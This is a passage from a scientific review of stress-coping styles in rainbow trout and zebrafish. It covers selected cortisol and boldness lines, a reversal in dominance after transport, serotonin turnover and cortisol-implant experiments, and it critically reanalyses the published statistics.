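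Differences can also pass from mother to offspring without genes, because an egg contains hormones and nutrients from the mother. Höglund, Gjøen and colleagues (2008), in *Parental stress-coping styles affect the behaviour of rainbow trout Oncorhynchus mykiss*, found that larvae of HR parents were more sensitive to environmental stress while they were still feeding on their yolk. They had not yet competed for food or rank, so social experience cannot explain the difference, but the contents of the egg could. Breeders can separate the effects of genes from those of the egg by crossing HR mothers with LR fathers and the reverse. If the egg matters, the offspring should resemble their mothers' line more closely.

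Differences between the lines at Windermere may also fail to persist when the fish are moved to new surroundings. Thomson and colleagues tested trout that had been moved from Windermere to Liverpool at least four months earlier. Ruiz-Gomez (2008) reported that behaviour in the two lines reversed after transport.

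## Trout whose behaviour reversed after transport

In the summer of 2005, a tank truck carried 300 adult third-generation trout, 150 from each line, from Windermere to a research station at Solbergstrand in Norway. Ruiz-Gomez, Kittilsen and colleagues (2008), in *Behavioral plasticity in rainbow trout (Oncorhynchus mykiss) with divergent coping styles*, expected LR fish to feed sooner in a strange tank and win most fights, as they usually do. Shortly after arrival, however, the HR fish fed sooner and won most fights.

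### The journey and the four tests

The researchers withheld food for five days before the two-day journey, so the fish went a week without eating. None died. Over the following year, the team compared the lines in four groups: adults that had stayed at Windermere, transported adults soon after arrival, transported adults a year later, and eight-month-old offspring of the transported fish.

In Norway, an HR fish and an LR fish of similar weight lived on either side of an opaque wall in an aquarium. Each day for a week, an experimenter dropped in pellets and scored each fish from 0 (ignored the food) to 3 (moved from pellet to pellet and ate everything). The team used each fish's total score as a measure of boldness, because a fish that soon returns to normal feeding scores higher. The experimenter then removed the wall and let the pair interact until one fish was clearly dominant, which never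 took more than three hours.

| Test point | Fights won by LR fish | Feeding scores over a week | Cortisol after confinement, LR and HR (ng/ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults that stayed at Windermere | 12 of 16 | Not tested | 58 and 153 |
| Adults just after transport | 4 of 19 | HR higher (p = 0.013) | 61 and 128 |
| Adults a year after transport | 5 of 11 | HR higher (p = 0.001) | Not tested |
| Offspring of transported fish | 15 of 15 | No difference (p = 0.62) | 37 and 70 |

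The published p-values for the fights overstate the strength of the first two results. If the lines were equally matched, one of them would win at least 12 of 16 fights about 8% of the time and at least 15 of 19 about 2% of the time, but Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues reported 3% and 0.1%. The change between the two results is better supported than either result alone, since a Fisher exact test comparing 12 of 16 with 4 of 19 gives p ≈ 0.002. The Windermere result also agrees with the earlier contests, in which LR fish won 43 of 46.

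The evidence that feeding reversed is weaker, because the Windermere laboratory had no glass aquaria and could not run the feeding test before transport. The only earlier figures came from other generations and other procedures, and were inconsistent about which line fed more readily. HR fish were bolder feeders in Norway, but those scores do not show that the same stock had been more cautious before the journey.

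The two sites also ran the fights differently. At Windermere each pair moved into a tank that was new to both fish, and observers noted their positions after three hours. In Norway the fish met in the aquarium where both had spent the week. This difference cannot fully explain the HR victories, because the offspring met in the same way as the transported adults and the LR offspring won every time. The Windermere adults were also much heavier than the newly arrived ones. The team describes the Windermere pairs as size-matched, but the HR fish averaged 742 g and the LR fish 645 g, so the HR fish lost despite a weight advantage.

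### Cortisol line as a predictor of the winner

Trout from the low-cortisol line won 75% of their paired fights at Windermere, 21% just after transport, 45% a year later and 100% among the offspring. Over all 61 fights they won 36, or 59%, which is not much better than chance.

That average combines two very different results. LR fish won 27 of 31 fights (87%) among untransported fish (the Windermere adults and the offspring), but only 9 of 30 (30%) among transported adults. Line still predicted the winner just after transport, when HR fish won 79% of fights, but nothing in the cortisol measurements indicated that the prediction should be reversed. With so few pairs, each percentage is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the LR win rate runs from 6% to 46% in the second test and from 17% to 77% in the third.

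Line did predict cortisol. HR fish released 2.6 times as much as LR fish at Windermere, 2.1 times as much just after transport and 1.9 times as much in the offspring. Cortisol levels are not comparable between sites, because the team confined fish for two hours in groups of three at Windermere and for half an hour alone in Norway, and the two laboratories used different assays. Both lines had the same treatment within each site, so the comparison between lines is valid.

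The paper's abstract describes higher cortisol after stress in HR fish at all sampling points, but the team ran no confinement test on the adults a year after transport and measured only their resting cortisol. Ruiz-Gómez's doctoral thesis, *Decoupling aggression and risk-taking* (2009), reports that this was somewhat higher in HR fish. In Norway, each fish either fought or went through the confinement test. It is therefore unknown how much cortisol a particular winner would have released under confinement, and the data cannot show whether cortisol predicted winners within a line.

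### Hunger as an explanation

Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues suspected that hunger caused the reversal. Over the week of fasting and transport, the average HR fish lost 12% of its weight (458 to 404 g) and the average LR fish lost 6% (426 to 401 g). Hungrier animals often take more risks for food and fight harder over it. Among the HR fish, the 13 winners with known weights had lost more weight than the four losers (p = 0.014). Weight loss made no difference to whether an LR fish won.

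If this is right, the trait the breeders selected for may have helped cause the reversal. Cortisol frees stored energy, so a fish with a strong cortisol response could burn more of its reserves during a long, stressful journey and arrive hungrier. The team did not test this link, and the HR fish may have lost more weight for other reasons.

Differences in length could also explain the link between weight loss and winning. The researchers matched pairs by weight after the journey, when HR fish had lost about twice as much weight as LR fish. An HR fish would therefore often have been heavier in Norway than the LR fish it met at Windermere. Fasting makes a fish thinner but not shorter, so the HR fish may have been longer than their opponents, and those that had lost the most weight would have had the greatest advantage in length. The paper reports no lengths, whereas the earlier contests at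 Windermere had matched pairs by length.

The timing of the fights also counts somewhat against the hunger explanation. Every pair was fed for a week before the wall came out, at up to 3% of body mass a day, and the HR fish had fed more readily. They may still have been short of energy, but the difference in hunger was probably smaller by then than on arrival. An experiment could separate the effects of fasting and transport by fasting fish without moving them, and by moving fish after a much shorter fast, but Ruiz-Gomez and colleagues did neither.

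Hunger explains the fish's behaviour less easily a year later. By their seventh day in isolation, 94% of HR fish and 55% of LR fish were eating, although the lines had grown at similar rates and both now averaged about 1.1 kg. The paper suggests that HR fish might still have carried a metabolic "debt" from the journey. In her thesis, Ruiz-Gómez proposes that experience also mattered. HR fish had won encounters soon after arrival, and because the lines then shared holding tanks, those wins might have offset the usual advantage of LR fish. This fits the results a year later, when each line won about half the fights, but only 38 of the 300 transported fish had taken part in the staged contests. The others could have gained such experience only in the holding tanks, where nobody recorded fights.

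The paper concludes that genetic differences determine social position only early in life. But the Windermere adults were as old as the transported fish, and the LR line still won most of the fights. The results match whether the fish had been transported better than they match age.

### Salt water, and whether the reversal happened again

Besides hunger and handling, the fish faced a change in salinity. They had lived in fresh water at Windermere, but the Norwegian station added salt water to their holding tanks to prevent fungal infections. Cortisol helps fish regulate salt, so the two lines might have adjusted differently. To test this, Ruiz-Gómez took 42 of the adults a year after transport, put each one alone in fresh, brackish or salt water, and scored their feeding for a week.

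Salt water reduced feeding in both lines. HR fish had higher feeding scores overall, but within a single salinity the difference was significant only in fresh water, where six of seven HR fish and three of seven LR fish were eating by the last day. If salt had made the HR fish bolder, the difference should have been largest in brackish or salt water. This retest makes it less likely that the feeding difference a year after transport was due to chance, but it used the same transported stock, so it does not show whether a second journey would have the same effect.

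Nobody appears to have repeated the journey itself. *Context dependent interaction between stress coping style, aggression, and social dominance*, a 2015 conference abstract reviewing work on the two lines, still describes HR dominance after food restriction and transport as the exception to the usual result and mentions no second case. The evidence for the reversal in fights therefore comes from 19 pairs from one shipment.

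The closest thing to an independent test of the feeding result used fish that had been transported only as eggs. Ruiz-Gómez had third-generation eggs shipped to Hirtshals in Denmark, where they hatched and grew up. She then put ten juveniles from each line in individual tanks, with a dark shelter at one end and food hidden in one arm of a small maze at the other. HR fish began eating after 9.8 days on average and LR fish after 19.5. These fish had not gone through a week of transport and fasting, so the HR line can be bolder without that experience.

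Ruiz-Gómez suggests that the shelter explains the result, because in earlier tests the fish had nowhere to hide and pellets fell in front of them. In her tank, the LR fish spent most of the time before their first meal in the shelter. She also suggests that HR fish may use more energy and so need food sooner. Neither idea has been tested directly, but the result weakens any claim that LR trout are bold feeders by nature.

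### Routines that survived the move

The maze gave a clearer result on flexibility. Once all 20 fish had learned where the food was, Ruiz-Gómez moved it into the open area between the shelter and the maze. HR fish found it in a median of 46 seconds and LR fish in 976. All ten LR fish swam over the food on their way to the maze, but only one HR fish did. When she put the food back and placed a blue rubber stopper in the way, LR fish reached the food in a median of 23 seconds, while HR fish took a median of 1,532 and several stayed in the shelter.

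Both results match the prediction that proactive animals follow routines and reactive animals respond to their surroundings. After a third change, which moved the food to the other arm of the maze, the two lines took similar times to find it, 516 seconds for HR fish and 565 for LR fish. Ruiz-Gómez thought this change might have been too slight, since both arms had always been open and smelled of food. The LR fish also searched for much less time when the stopper was present, so neither style was better at finding food in general.

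Höglund, Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Contrasting Coping Styles Meet the Wall*, found similar rigidity in the sixth generation, also in Denmark. They let smaller HR and LR trout learn to escape a large, aggressive trout through a hole in a wall. Both lines learned equally fast, taking a median of three sessions. The researchers then blocked the hole with a transparent sheet, and the LR fish tried to swim through it more often than the HR fish. Only seven HR and six LR fish took part in this test. The LR fish were also lighter on average, at 244 g against 321 g, so they may have had more reason to keep trying.

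The team also measured the turnover of dopamine, another signalling chemical, in a part of the forebrain that researchers compare to the mammalian amygdala. In LR fish, turnover was higher after the blocked escape than in fish left alone, while in HR fish it was the same in both groups. The difference in flexibility may therefore have a basis in the brain that does not depend on cortisol. The lines differed in flexibility in both groups of fish raised in Denmark, but nobody gave the maze test to the adults whose boldness had reversed, so it is unknown whether the difference in routine formation would have persisted after the same journey.

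### Hunger and company in unselected trout

Trout from ordinary stock also change their boldness with circumstances. Thomson, Watts and colleagues (2012, *Plasticity of boldness in rainbow trout, Oncorhynchus mykiss*) classed fish as bold or shy by how soon they approached a strange object. For a week they then gave each fish either a full ration or a very small one, and either no threat, a daily strike from a plastic heron's head at a fixed time, or the same strike at random times. Bold fish became slower to approach a new object, with the median rising from 19 to 138 seconds. Most shy fish still did not approach within the ten minutes allowed.

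Neither ration nor level of threat explained the change in approach time. The ration result is weak evidence against the hunger explanation for the Norwegian fish, because even the trout on the small ration did not lose weight during the week, whereas the transported HR fish had lost 12%. Chance would also produce some of the change in the bold group, because the researchers had chosen those fish for very fast first approaches, and a fish that is unusually quick by chance on one day will tend to be slower on the next.

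The social surroundings may matter as well. In *HPI reactivity does not reflect changes in personality among trout*, Thomson, Watts and colleagues (2016) moved 34 trout, one at a time, into established groups of nine bold or nine shy fish for a week. Bold newcomers became shyer in either kind of group, and shy newcomers stayed shy. The researchers then lifted each newcomer out of the water for a minute and measured its cortisol 15 minutes later. The cortisol response was related to the fish's boldness before it joined the group, not to the change in its behaviour.

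As in the transported trout, behaviour had changed while cortisol still matched an earlier classification. The researchers took blood only once, after the week in company, because they judged that sampling such small fish beforehand would be too dangerous, so they could not check whether each fish's cortisol response had stayed the same. No fish spent the week alone for comparison, so some of the apparent loss of boldness could again come from choosing fish on a single fast approach.

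## Zebrafish bred for bold or shy behaviour

The Windermere breeders selected trout by their cortisol levels and then looked for changes in behaviour. The reverse experiment is to select parents for their behaviour and then measure cortisol in their descendants. Any difference in cortisol between the lines would be a correlated response to selection. Two American laboratories have tried this with zebrafish, and only one found a difference.

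### Breeding for stillness

Wong, Perrin and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing behavioral responses across multiple assays of stress and anxiety in zebrafish*, introduced two lines descended from about 200 wild fish caught near Gaighata in India. They gave each fish an open field test, alone in a bare arena, and recorded how long it stayed still. The fish that stayed still longest became the parents of one line, and those that stayed still least the parents of the other. The laboratory has selected fish this way in every generation since, reaching nine generations by 2019 and fourteen by 2026. *Characterizing the neurotranscriptomic states in alternative stress coping styles* describes the test in a later generation, when it lasted five minutes and a fish counted as stationary if it moved more slowly than 0.1 cm per second.

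The researchers call the still line reactive and the other proactive, though some later papers call them shy and bold, respectively. The proactive fish also took more risks in five other tests, so the lines differ in more than the selected behaviour. That behaviour is also consistent. In *Repeatability and reliability of exploratory behavior in proactive and reactive zebrafish*, Baker, Goodman and colleagues (2018) tested the same fish over five weeks and found that stationary time was the most repeatable of three measures. It was more repeatable in the reactive line than in the proactive line.

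Fear may not be the only reason the reactive fish keep still. They have a smaller tail region and make slower escape starts than the proactive fish, and a weaker swimmer might move less in an empty arena without being more afraid. As with the trout, there is only one line of each kind, so genetic drift could also explain some of the difference between them.

### Cortisol in an unfamiliar tank

Wong, French and Russ (2019), in *Differences in stress reactivity between zebrafish with alternative stress coping styles*, asked whether nine generations of selection on stillness had changed cortisol levels. They stressed the fish by moving them to an unfamiliar tank holding two litres of water. They killed 12 fish per line straight from the home tanks, 24 per line after six minutes in the new tank and 12 per line after 30 minutes. They extracted cortisol from the whole body, which may have produced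 the wrong ranking in the young trout. Zebrafish cortisol usually peaks 10 to 15 minutes after a stressor begins, so they used the six-minute samples to represent the rise and the 30-minute samples to represent the recovery.

| Comparison | Home tank | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive against proactive line | No difference (p = 0.81) | Reactive higher (p = 0.00002) | No difference (p = 0.54) |
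| Males against females | No difference (p = 0.57) | Males higher (p = 0.006) | No difference (p = 0.10) |
| Reactive line against its own resting level | – | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.006) |
| Proactive line against its own resting level | – | Higher (p = 0.006) | Borderline (p = 0.053) |

At six minutes, the two lines differed by roughly one standard deviation, estimated from the published t-value of 2.49 for 12 fish taken at random from each line (2.49 × √(2/12) ≈ 1.0). This is a large difference, in the direction that coping-style theory predicts.

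The other half of the six-minute fish, and all the 30-minute fish, had to pass a behavioural screen. Zebrafish under stress tend to stay near the bottom, so the researchers accepted a reactive fish only if it spent more than 151 of the first 360 seconds in the lower half of the tank, and a proactive fish only if it spent more than 151 seconds in the upper half. They rejected 20 reactive and 195 proactive fish to get 24 from each line.

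The rejected proactive fish, 89% of those screened, must each have spent at least 209 seconds in the lower half, and the rejected reactive fish, 45% of those screened, must each have spent at least that long in the upper half. Surprisingly, the reactive line swam higher than the proactive line by this measure, although Wong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on unscreened fish that found the opposite. Klucas and Wong (2026), in *Differential Adenosine Signaling and Effects of Acute Caffeine Exposure*, later compared 30 fish of each line and found no difference in depth (p = 0.74), but the reactive fish froze for longer and swam less. The lines seem to differ reliably in movement but not in depth.

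The screening probably did not cause the cortisol difference at six minutes, because screened and randomly chosen fish of the same line had similar cortisol (p = 0.38). The screening is a bigger problem at 30 minutes, because every proactive fish measured then came from the unusual 11% that had stayed high in the tank.

Cortisol predicted the behaviour of individual fish poorly. With both lines combined, its correlation was −0.03 with time spent in the upper half and 0.06 with distance swum. Within the reactive line, fish with more cortisol spent more time in the upper half (r = 0.43), supposedly the bolder behaviour. Wong and colleagues suggest that reactive fish are more responsive to small changes in cortisol. If so, the hormone made these fish less cautious, and extra cortisol cannot explain why the line is shy.

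### Peak, speed or recovery

Reactive and proactive fish had the same resting cortisol, but the reactive fish had more after six minutes. They may have started releasing it sooner, released it faster, or followed the same time course to a higher peak. Wong and colleagues favour faster release with a similar peak, partly because Tudorache and colleagues found that bold and shy zebrafish from unselected stock reached equal peaks at the same time. Nobody sampled the selected lines between six and 30 minutes, so the height and timing of their peaks are unknown.

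Which line recovers faster is just as uncertain. Cortisol fell significantly between six and 30 minutes only in the reactive line, but these fish also had further to fall, so the drop does not necessarily mean that they recover better. If their peak was higher, they must have recovered faster to match the proactive fish by 30 minutes. If they reached the same peak sooner, they had more time to come down, so equal levels at 30 minutes would mean they recovered more slowly. The second possibility fits better with the unselected fish studied by Tudorache and colleagues, in which proactive fish returned to resting levels faster.

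The two experiments also measured different kinds of recovery. Tudorache's fish were recovering from being netted, while Wong's fish were still in the unfamiliar tank and may have been getting used to it. With 12 fish per line, Wong and colleagues would have missed a difference of one standard deviation about a third of the time. Their experiment supports a difference in the early rise but does not settle whether the lines differ in peak or recovery.

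### Bold fish with ordinary cortisol

The second laboratory selected on a different behaviour, position in the tank. *The Quantitative Genetic Architecture of the Bold-Shy Continuum in Zebrafish, Danio rerio* describes how its researchers tested randomly chosen adults from a laboratory strain for three behaviours and chose this one as the most repeatable. *Brain transcriptome variation among behaviorally distinct strains of zebrafish (Danio rerio)* defines it as the share of time a fish spends within one body length of the front of the tank, nearest the human observer. Domesticated zebrafish tended to stay at the front near the surface, while wild ones stayed at the back near the bottom.

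Oswald, Drew and colleagues (2012), in *Is Behavioral Variation along the Bold-Shy Continuum Associated with Variation*, compared stressed and unstressed fish from lines selected for bold or shy behaviour. The lines differed in the activity of brain genes for glucocorticoid receptors and of genes that regulate the production of stress hormones but, to the researchers' surprise, not in cortisol. They concluded that bold behaviour is associated with lower activity of stress-axis genes, but that changes in the stress axis may not cause boldness.

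The two laboratories may disagree because they selected for different behaviours. Fish that stay near a person may have learned that people bring food, or may be less wary of people in particular. Selecting such fish could produce a tame line without changing how strongly the fish respond to a net or a strange tank. Wong's laboratory instead chose fish by their behaviour during a stressful test, which is closer to selecting on the stress response itself. But the studies also differ in founding stock and stress procedure, and neither laboratory has tested the other's fish, so this explanation remains a guess.

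Sex differences also varied between the two laboratories' lines. Oswald and colleagues found that females were bolder than males and had less cortisol, as the coping-style model would predict. In Wong's lines, males also had more cortisol under stress, but they were bolder than females. They swam further in 2019, and Klucas and Wong found that they also froze for less time. Shyness in Wong's fish was therefore associated with high cortisol when lines were compared, but with low cortisol when sexes were compared. A single mechanism cannot easily produce both patterns, although sex hormones could affect movement and cortisol separately.

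### Gene activity in the brain

*Characterizing the neurotranscriptomic states* used RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, on the brains of unstressed fish from Wong's two lines. The activity of 1,953 genes differed between the lines. Wong and colleagues picked out three that might explain the cortisol result, all more active in the reactive line. One makes a receptor for CRF, the hormone at the start of the stress axis, and the other two make enzymes that inactivate cortisol. They suggest that reactive fish may be ready both to raise cortisol quickly and to clear it quickly.

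This fits the data, but among so many genes, a few would probably have a plausible link to stress whatever had caused the lines to differ. The brain measurements also cannot show how much cortisol the interrenal cells make. The glucocorticoid receptor gene, which differed in activity between Oswald's lines, was equally active in both of Wong's.

Klucas and Wong studied adenosine, a chemical that mostly quiets nerve cells and whose receptors caffeine blocks. They kept 15 fish from each line in caffeine solution for 15 minutes and 15 in plain water, then put each fish in an unfamiliar tank. They expected caffeine to make the fish more anxious, especially the reactive ones. Instead, treated fish swam further and faster, and the effect was clear only in reactive males.

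The activity of several adenosine genes also differed between the lines. The gene for adenosine deaminase, which breaks adenosine down, was more active in the reactive fish in 2026, but the earlier sequencing study had found it more active in the proactive fish. Stress could explain the reversal, because the 2026 brains came from fish that had just spent 30 minutes in a strange tank, while the earlier ones came from undisturbed fish. Further breeding could also explain it, since the fish in the two studies were several generations apart. Differences in gene activity measured on one occasion are therefore not enough to identify a stable cause of the lines' behaviour.

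### Learning from food and from danger

Each line seems to learn some things faster than the other. In *Contextual fear learning and memory differ between stress coping styles in zebrafish*, researchers taught 24 fish from each line to associate a place with alarm substance, a chemical cue of danger, and the reactive fish learned faster. *Npas4a expression in the teleost forebrain is associated with stress coping style* linked this difference to the activity of *npas4a*, a gene that switches on in active nerve cells, in several forebrain regions.

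The proactive line did better when trained with food. In *Bold zebrafish (Danio rerio) learn faster in a classical associative learning task*, the experimenters showed each fish a grey and a checkered pattern and paired brine shrimp with the one it had initially avoided. The proactive fish first showed a changed preference after three of the 11 days of training, and the reactive fish after seven.

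In the preprint *Differences in interactions between brain regions across personality types while learning*, Corcoran and Wong (2026) looked in the brain for the cause of the difference in learning between the lines. They trained fish in the same task for three or seven days and counted active nerve cells in 12 brain regions, including cells that make dopamine or serotonin. Neither the general activity of single regions nor the activity of dopamine and serotonin cells explained the difference. After seven days of training, however, activity in a region comparable to the mammalian olfactory cortex rose together with activity in a region comparable to the hippocampus in proactive fish, while in reactive fish one rose as the other fell. Corcoran and Wong suggest that the lines process the value of food differently.

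The behaviour in this experiment gives that explanation little support. All the fish came to spend more time with the trained pattern, including controls that had received only water with it, and the lines did not differ. Corcoran and Wong acknowledge that the fish may not have learned the association by the time of the test, after three days. They attribute the result to smaller groups and fewer test trials. When they reanalysed only the first test trial of the 2025 experiment, the proactive line's advantage also disappeared. The brain difference cannot explain a learning difference that the same fish did not show, and it comes from only ten proactive and nine reactive fish.

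### Boldness and winning fights

Bold zebrafish might also win more fights, as trout from the low-cortisol line usually do. Dahlbom, Lagman and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Boldness Predicts Social Status in Zebrafish (Danio rerio)*, using 32 wild-caught fish that had not been selected for boldness. Each fish spent 15 minutes in an empty arena, 15 with a small roof to hide under, and 15 with an unfamiliar Lego brick. At least a week later, the researchers paired fish of the same sex and similar weight for three days and noted which one patrolled the tank and attacked more. They then matched winners with winners and losers with losers. One pair was lost when a female died of a wound, leaving eight fish that won both contests and seven that lost both.

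The eventual winners had spent more time in the centre of the empty arena during the second and third five-minute periods (p = 0.008 and p = 0.003). A statistical model built from all 18 behavioural measures correctly classified all 15 fish as winners or losers, but with that many measures a model can often separate two small groups by chance. Dahlbom and colleagues also estimated how well the model would predict fish it had not been fitted to, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The model scored 0.22, and it scored below zero when they used only the first five minutes of each test.

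The losers spent more time near the Lego brick in the first five minutes than the winners did, which would usually count as bold. The double winners were also heavier on average than the double losers (0.45 g against 0.36 g). Chance could produce that difference in groups this small, but size often decides fights between fish. The study gives reasonable evidence that time in the open is associated with later dominance, but much weaker evidence that boldness in general predicts rank.

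*Effects of Stress Coping Styles and Social Defeat on Zebrafish Behaviour* supports a link between boldness and aggression. Before any staged contests, male zebrafish selected as bold were more aggressive than males selected as shy. After repeated contests, being bold or shy still affected a fish's behaviour and brain gene activity more than winning or losing did. In the transported trout, by contrast, a change of circumstances reversed which line won.

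### Selecting on behaviour and selecting on cortisol

Both breeding designs estimate the same quantity. The genetic correlation between the cortisol response and a behaviour, r_A, is one number, whichever of the two traits the breeder selects. A laboratory that ran both experiments on one stock could calculate it:

r_A² = (CR_B / R_B) × (CR_C / R_C)

R_B is the change in behaviour when the breeder selects on behaviour, and CR_B is the change in behaviour when the breeder selects on cortisol. R_C is the change in cortisol under selection on cortisol, and CR_C is the change in cortisol under selection on behaviour. For example, if selecting on behaviour separates two lines by 1.5 standard deviations of behaviour and selecting on cortisol separates them by 0.6, then CR_B/R_B is 0.4. If R_C is 2 and CR_C is 0.8, then CR_C/R_C is also 0.4, and the genetic correlation r_A is √(0.4 × 0.4), or 0.4.

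The trout and zebrafish experiments used different species, stressors and behaviours, so they cannot supply these four numbers. They can only show whether selecting on one trait moved the other in the expected direction. In trout, selecting on cortisol changed dominance as expected but gave mixed results for boldness and aggression. In zebrafish, selecting on stillness changed cortisol as expected, but selecting on position in the tank did not change cortisol.

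A genetic correlation also does not show which trait causes the other. Wong and colleagues selected on behaviour and cortisol followed, which they take as indirect evidence that the cortisol response is a consequence of coping style. The same reasoning would make behaviour a consequence of cortisol in the trout, which were selected on cortisol. Both results would also appear if a third factor, such as the CRF system, affected both traits. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been selecting on cortisol indirectly.

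A fish can keep still because it is afraid, swims weakly or has little need to explore, and a breeder who selects for stillness favours all three. Selection on behaviour therefore shows which physiological changes tend to accompany a behaviour, but it may change the behaviour without changing cortisol. Selection on cortisol is more specific about physiology, but any behaviour may follow, and researchers have to decide afterwards whether a result such as staying in a cage counts as bold.

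The cortisol difference between the trout lines lasted through four hours of confinement, but the difference between the zebrafish lines had disappeared after 30 minutes in a strange tank. Confinement is probably the harsher stressor, and a mild stressor may leave too little cortisol in either line for a difference to persist. Testing both zebrafish lines under prolonged confinement, with samples every few minutes at the start, would show whether the species really differ.

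In Oswald's fish, boldness changed over generations but cortisol did not. This is the strongest evidence here for the two-tier model, in which the style and strength of a stress response vary independently. Wong's lines fit the original single scale better, at least during the first few minutes of stress. The laboratories measured boldness differently, so the conflict may come as much from how they defined "bold" as from the biology of stress.

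## Experiments that change serotonin or cortisol

Giving cortisol to a random half of a group of ordinary trout is a better test of whether the hormone changes behaviour than selective breeding is, because breeders who select for cortisol or stillness cannot control which other traits change too. Biologists have run such experiments with both cortisol and serotonin, and the results depend heavily on how long the treatment lasts.

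### Serotonin and its turnover

Most of the serotonin cells in a fish's brain lie in the raphe, a cluster in the hindbrain. Backström and Winberg (2017), in *Serotonin Coordinates Responses to Social Stress*, describe how these cells work. They make serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid that fish get from food. The enzyme tryptophan hydroxylase carries out the slowest step, which limits how fast the cells can make serotonin. An active cell releases serotonin, which acts on receptors on other cells until a transporter protein carries it back into the cell that released it, where another enzyme breaks it down into 5-hydroxyindoleacetic acid (5-HIAA).

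The form of tryptophan hydroxylase in the zebrafish raphe works at about half its maximum speed at normal tryptophan levels. Its speed as a share of the maximum is S / (S + K), where S is the amount of tryptophan and K is the amount that gives half the maximum speed. If S equals K, doubling S raises this share from 1/2 to 2/3, so the cells make a third more serotonin. A change of diet can therefore alter the brain's serotonin.

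Researchers estimate how much serotonin the cells have been releasing from its turnover, which is the amount of 5-HIAA in a piece of brain tissue divided by the amount of serotonin. Ferrari, Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Physiological responses during acute stress recovery depend on stress coping style*, measured both chemicals in the forebrains of sea bass. One group of control fish averaged 41.3 units of 5-HIAA and 303.6 of serotonin, while similar fish that had spent half an hour in shallow water averaged 94.4 and 294.3.

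Control: 41.3 / 303.6 = 0.14

Confined: 94.4 / 294.3 = 0.32

Turnover, the ratio of 5-HIAA to serotonin, more than doubled although the amount of serotonin hardly changed. The extra 5-HIAA suggests that the cells had released more serotonin and broken more of it down. But turnover would also have reached 0.32 if 5-HIAA had stayed at 41.3 and serotonin had fallen to 129, which would not require the cells to release more. Drugs can also make the ratio misleading. Fluoxetine (Prozac) blocks the serotonin transporter, so serotonin stays outside the cells longer and less of it breaks down. Turnover then falls even though the receptors are getting more serotonin.

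### Winning and losing

When two trout fight for dominance, serotonin turnover rises quickly in both. After the fight, the winner's turnover returns to normal, but the loser's stays high for as long as the two live together. The loser also attacks, eats and moves less. Backström and Winberg point out that neither fish shows this inhibition during the fight, when turnover is high in both, so a short burst of serotonin activity does not have the same effect as a long one. Winberg and Hubená suggest that a surge of dopamine during the fight may offset the serotonin, or that prolonged serotonin release may slowly alter the connections between nerve cells.

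*Social Regulation of Neurogenesis in Teleosts* (Sørensen, Øverli and colleagues, 2007) reports measurements from trout that had lived in pairs for four days and from undisturbed trout kept alone.

| Average | Kept alone | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-HIAA in the brain stem (ng/g) | 69.7 | 73.7 | 105.8 |
| Blood cortisol (ng/ml) | 33.3 | 22.9 | 88.0 |
| Newly divided forebrain cells (per mm³) | 2,041 | 1,634 | 1,276 |

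Defeat probably caused most of the difference in serotonin activity and cortisol between winners and losers, although the groups were small and their averages uncertain. If the losers had been high in both before they fought, the fish kept alone, a random mix of likely winners and losers, should have fallen about halfway between the two groups. Instead, they were much closer to the winners on both measures. Sørensen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the cell counts, where the lone fish had the highest value of all.

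Some differences between winners and losers seem to exist before they fight. Animals that feed soon after moving to a new place usually win later fights, and Summers and colleagues used this to identify likely winners and losers while the animals were still living alone. Serotonin activity in several brain regions already differed between the two groups. Sloman and colleagues found that trout with higher cortisol before meeting an opponent were more likely to lose, which led another team to test whether cortisol itself makes trout lose.

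### Cortisol and rank

DiBattista and colleagues (2005), in *The effects of cortisol administration on social status*, injected trout with cortisol in liquid coconut oil, at a dose of 110 mg per kilogram of body weight. The oil solidified inside the fish and released the hormone slowly. Each treated fish spent two days behind a divider and then five days with an untreated opponent, while observers scored both fish on feeding, position in the tank, attacks and fin damage.

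When the opponents were the same length, the cortisol-treated fish became subordinate in 10 of 14 pairs. This result was reported as significant, with a chi-squared value of 5.14, but a 10–4 split gives only 2.57. The other published values are also double what the numbers of pairs give, probably because the analysis counted both fish in each pair although a pair has only one outcome. If cortisol had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

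The second comparison gives stronger evidence. The longer fish won in 12 of 14 untreated pairs of unequal length, but in only 4 of 10 pairs when it had a cortisol implant (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.03). Together, the two results make it likely that a lasting rise in cortisol lowers a trout's chance of winning, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

DiBattista and colleagues also gave some trout cortisol together with RU486, a drug that blocks the glucocorticoid receptor. These fish won and lost about equally often against untreated fish of the same length. The drug seems to have cancelled cortisol's effect, but ten pairs are too few to tell whether the block was complete, partial or absent. No fish received an oil implant without cortisol, because in pilot trials such implants raised cortisol in some fish but not in others. The injection itself could therefore have contributed to the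 defeats.

Cortisol might make trout lose fights by raising serotonin activity in the brain. To test this, the team gave other trout cortisol implants (50 mg/kg) and measured serotonin turnover, the ratio of 5-HIAA to serotonin, after five days. Turnover rose in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain, and RU486 prevented the rise. But it rose because serotonin had fallen while 5-HIAA stayed the same, so the cells may not have released more serotonin. In the hypothalamus, turnover fell, and RU486 did not prevent this. Subordinate fish usually have high turnover in both regions, so the implants only partly reproduced the brain chemistry of a defeated trout.

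### Cortisol, movement and memory

Cortisol can have opposite effects at different times. In a 2002 experiment by Øverli and colleagues, trout moved more 1.5 hours after eating food treated with cortisol, but less at 48.5 hours. *Evaluation of the effects of exogenous cortisol manipulation* (2023) cites this result to help explain why wild bluegill sunfish given cortisol behaved like the controls after 48 hours, although the researchers had expected them to explore more. *Chronic Plasma Cortisol Elevation Does Not Promote Riskier Behavior* (2019) reports a similar null result. There, fish received implants with 25 mg/kg of cortisol or plain implants, and 48 hours later the researchers tested some of them with a model predator and the smell of pike.

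Cortisol may not affect boldness in these fish, or 48 hours may have been the wrong time to test them. A single test could miss an early increase in activity and a later decrease. Testing fish at several intervals after the same treatment would help to settle this.

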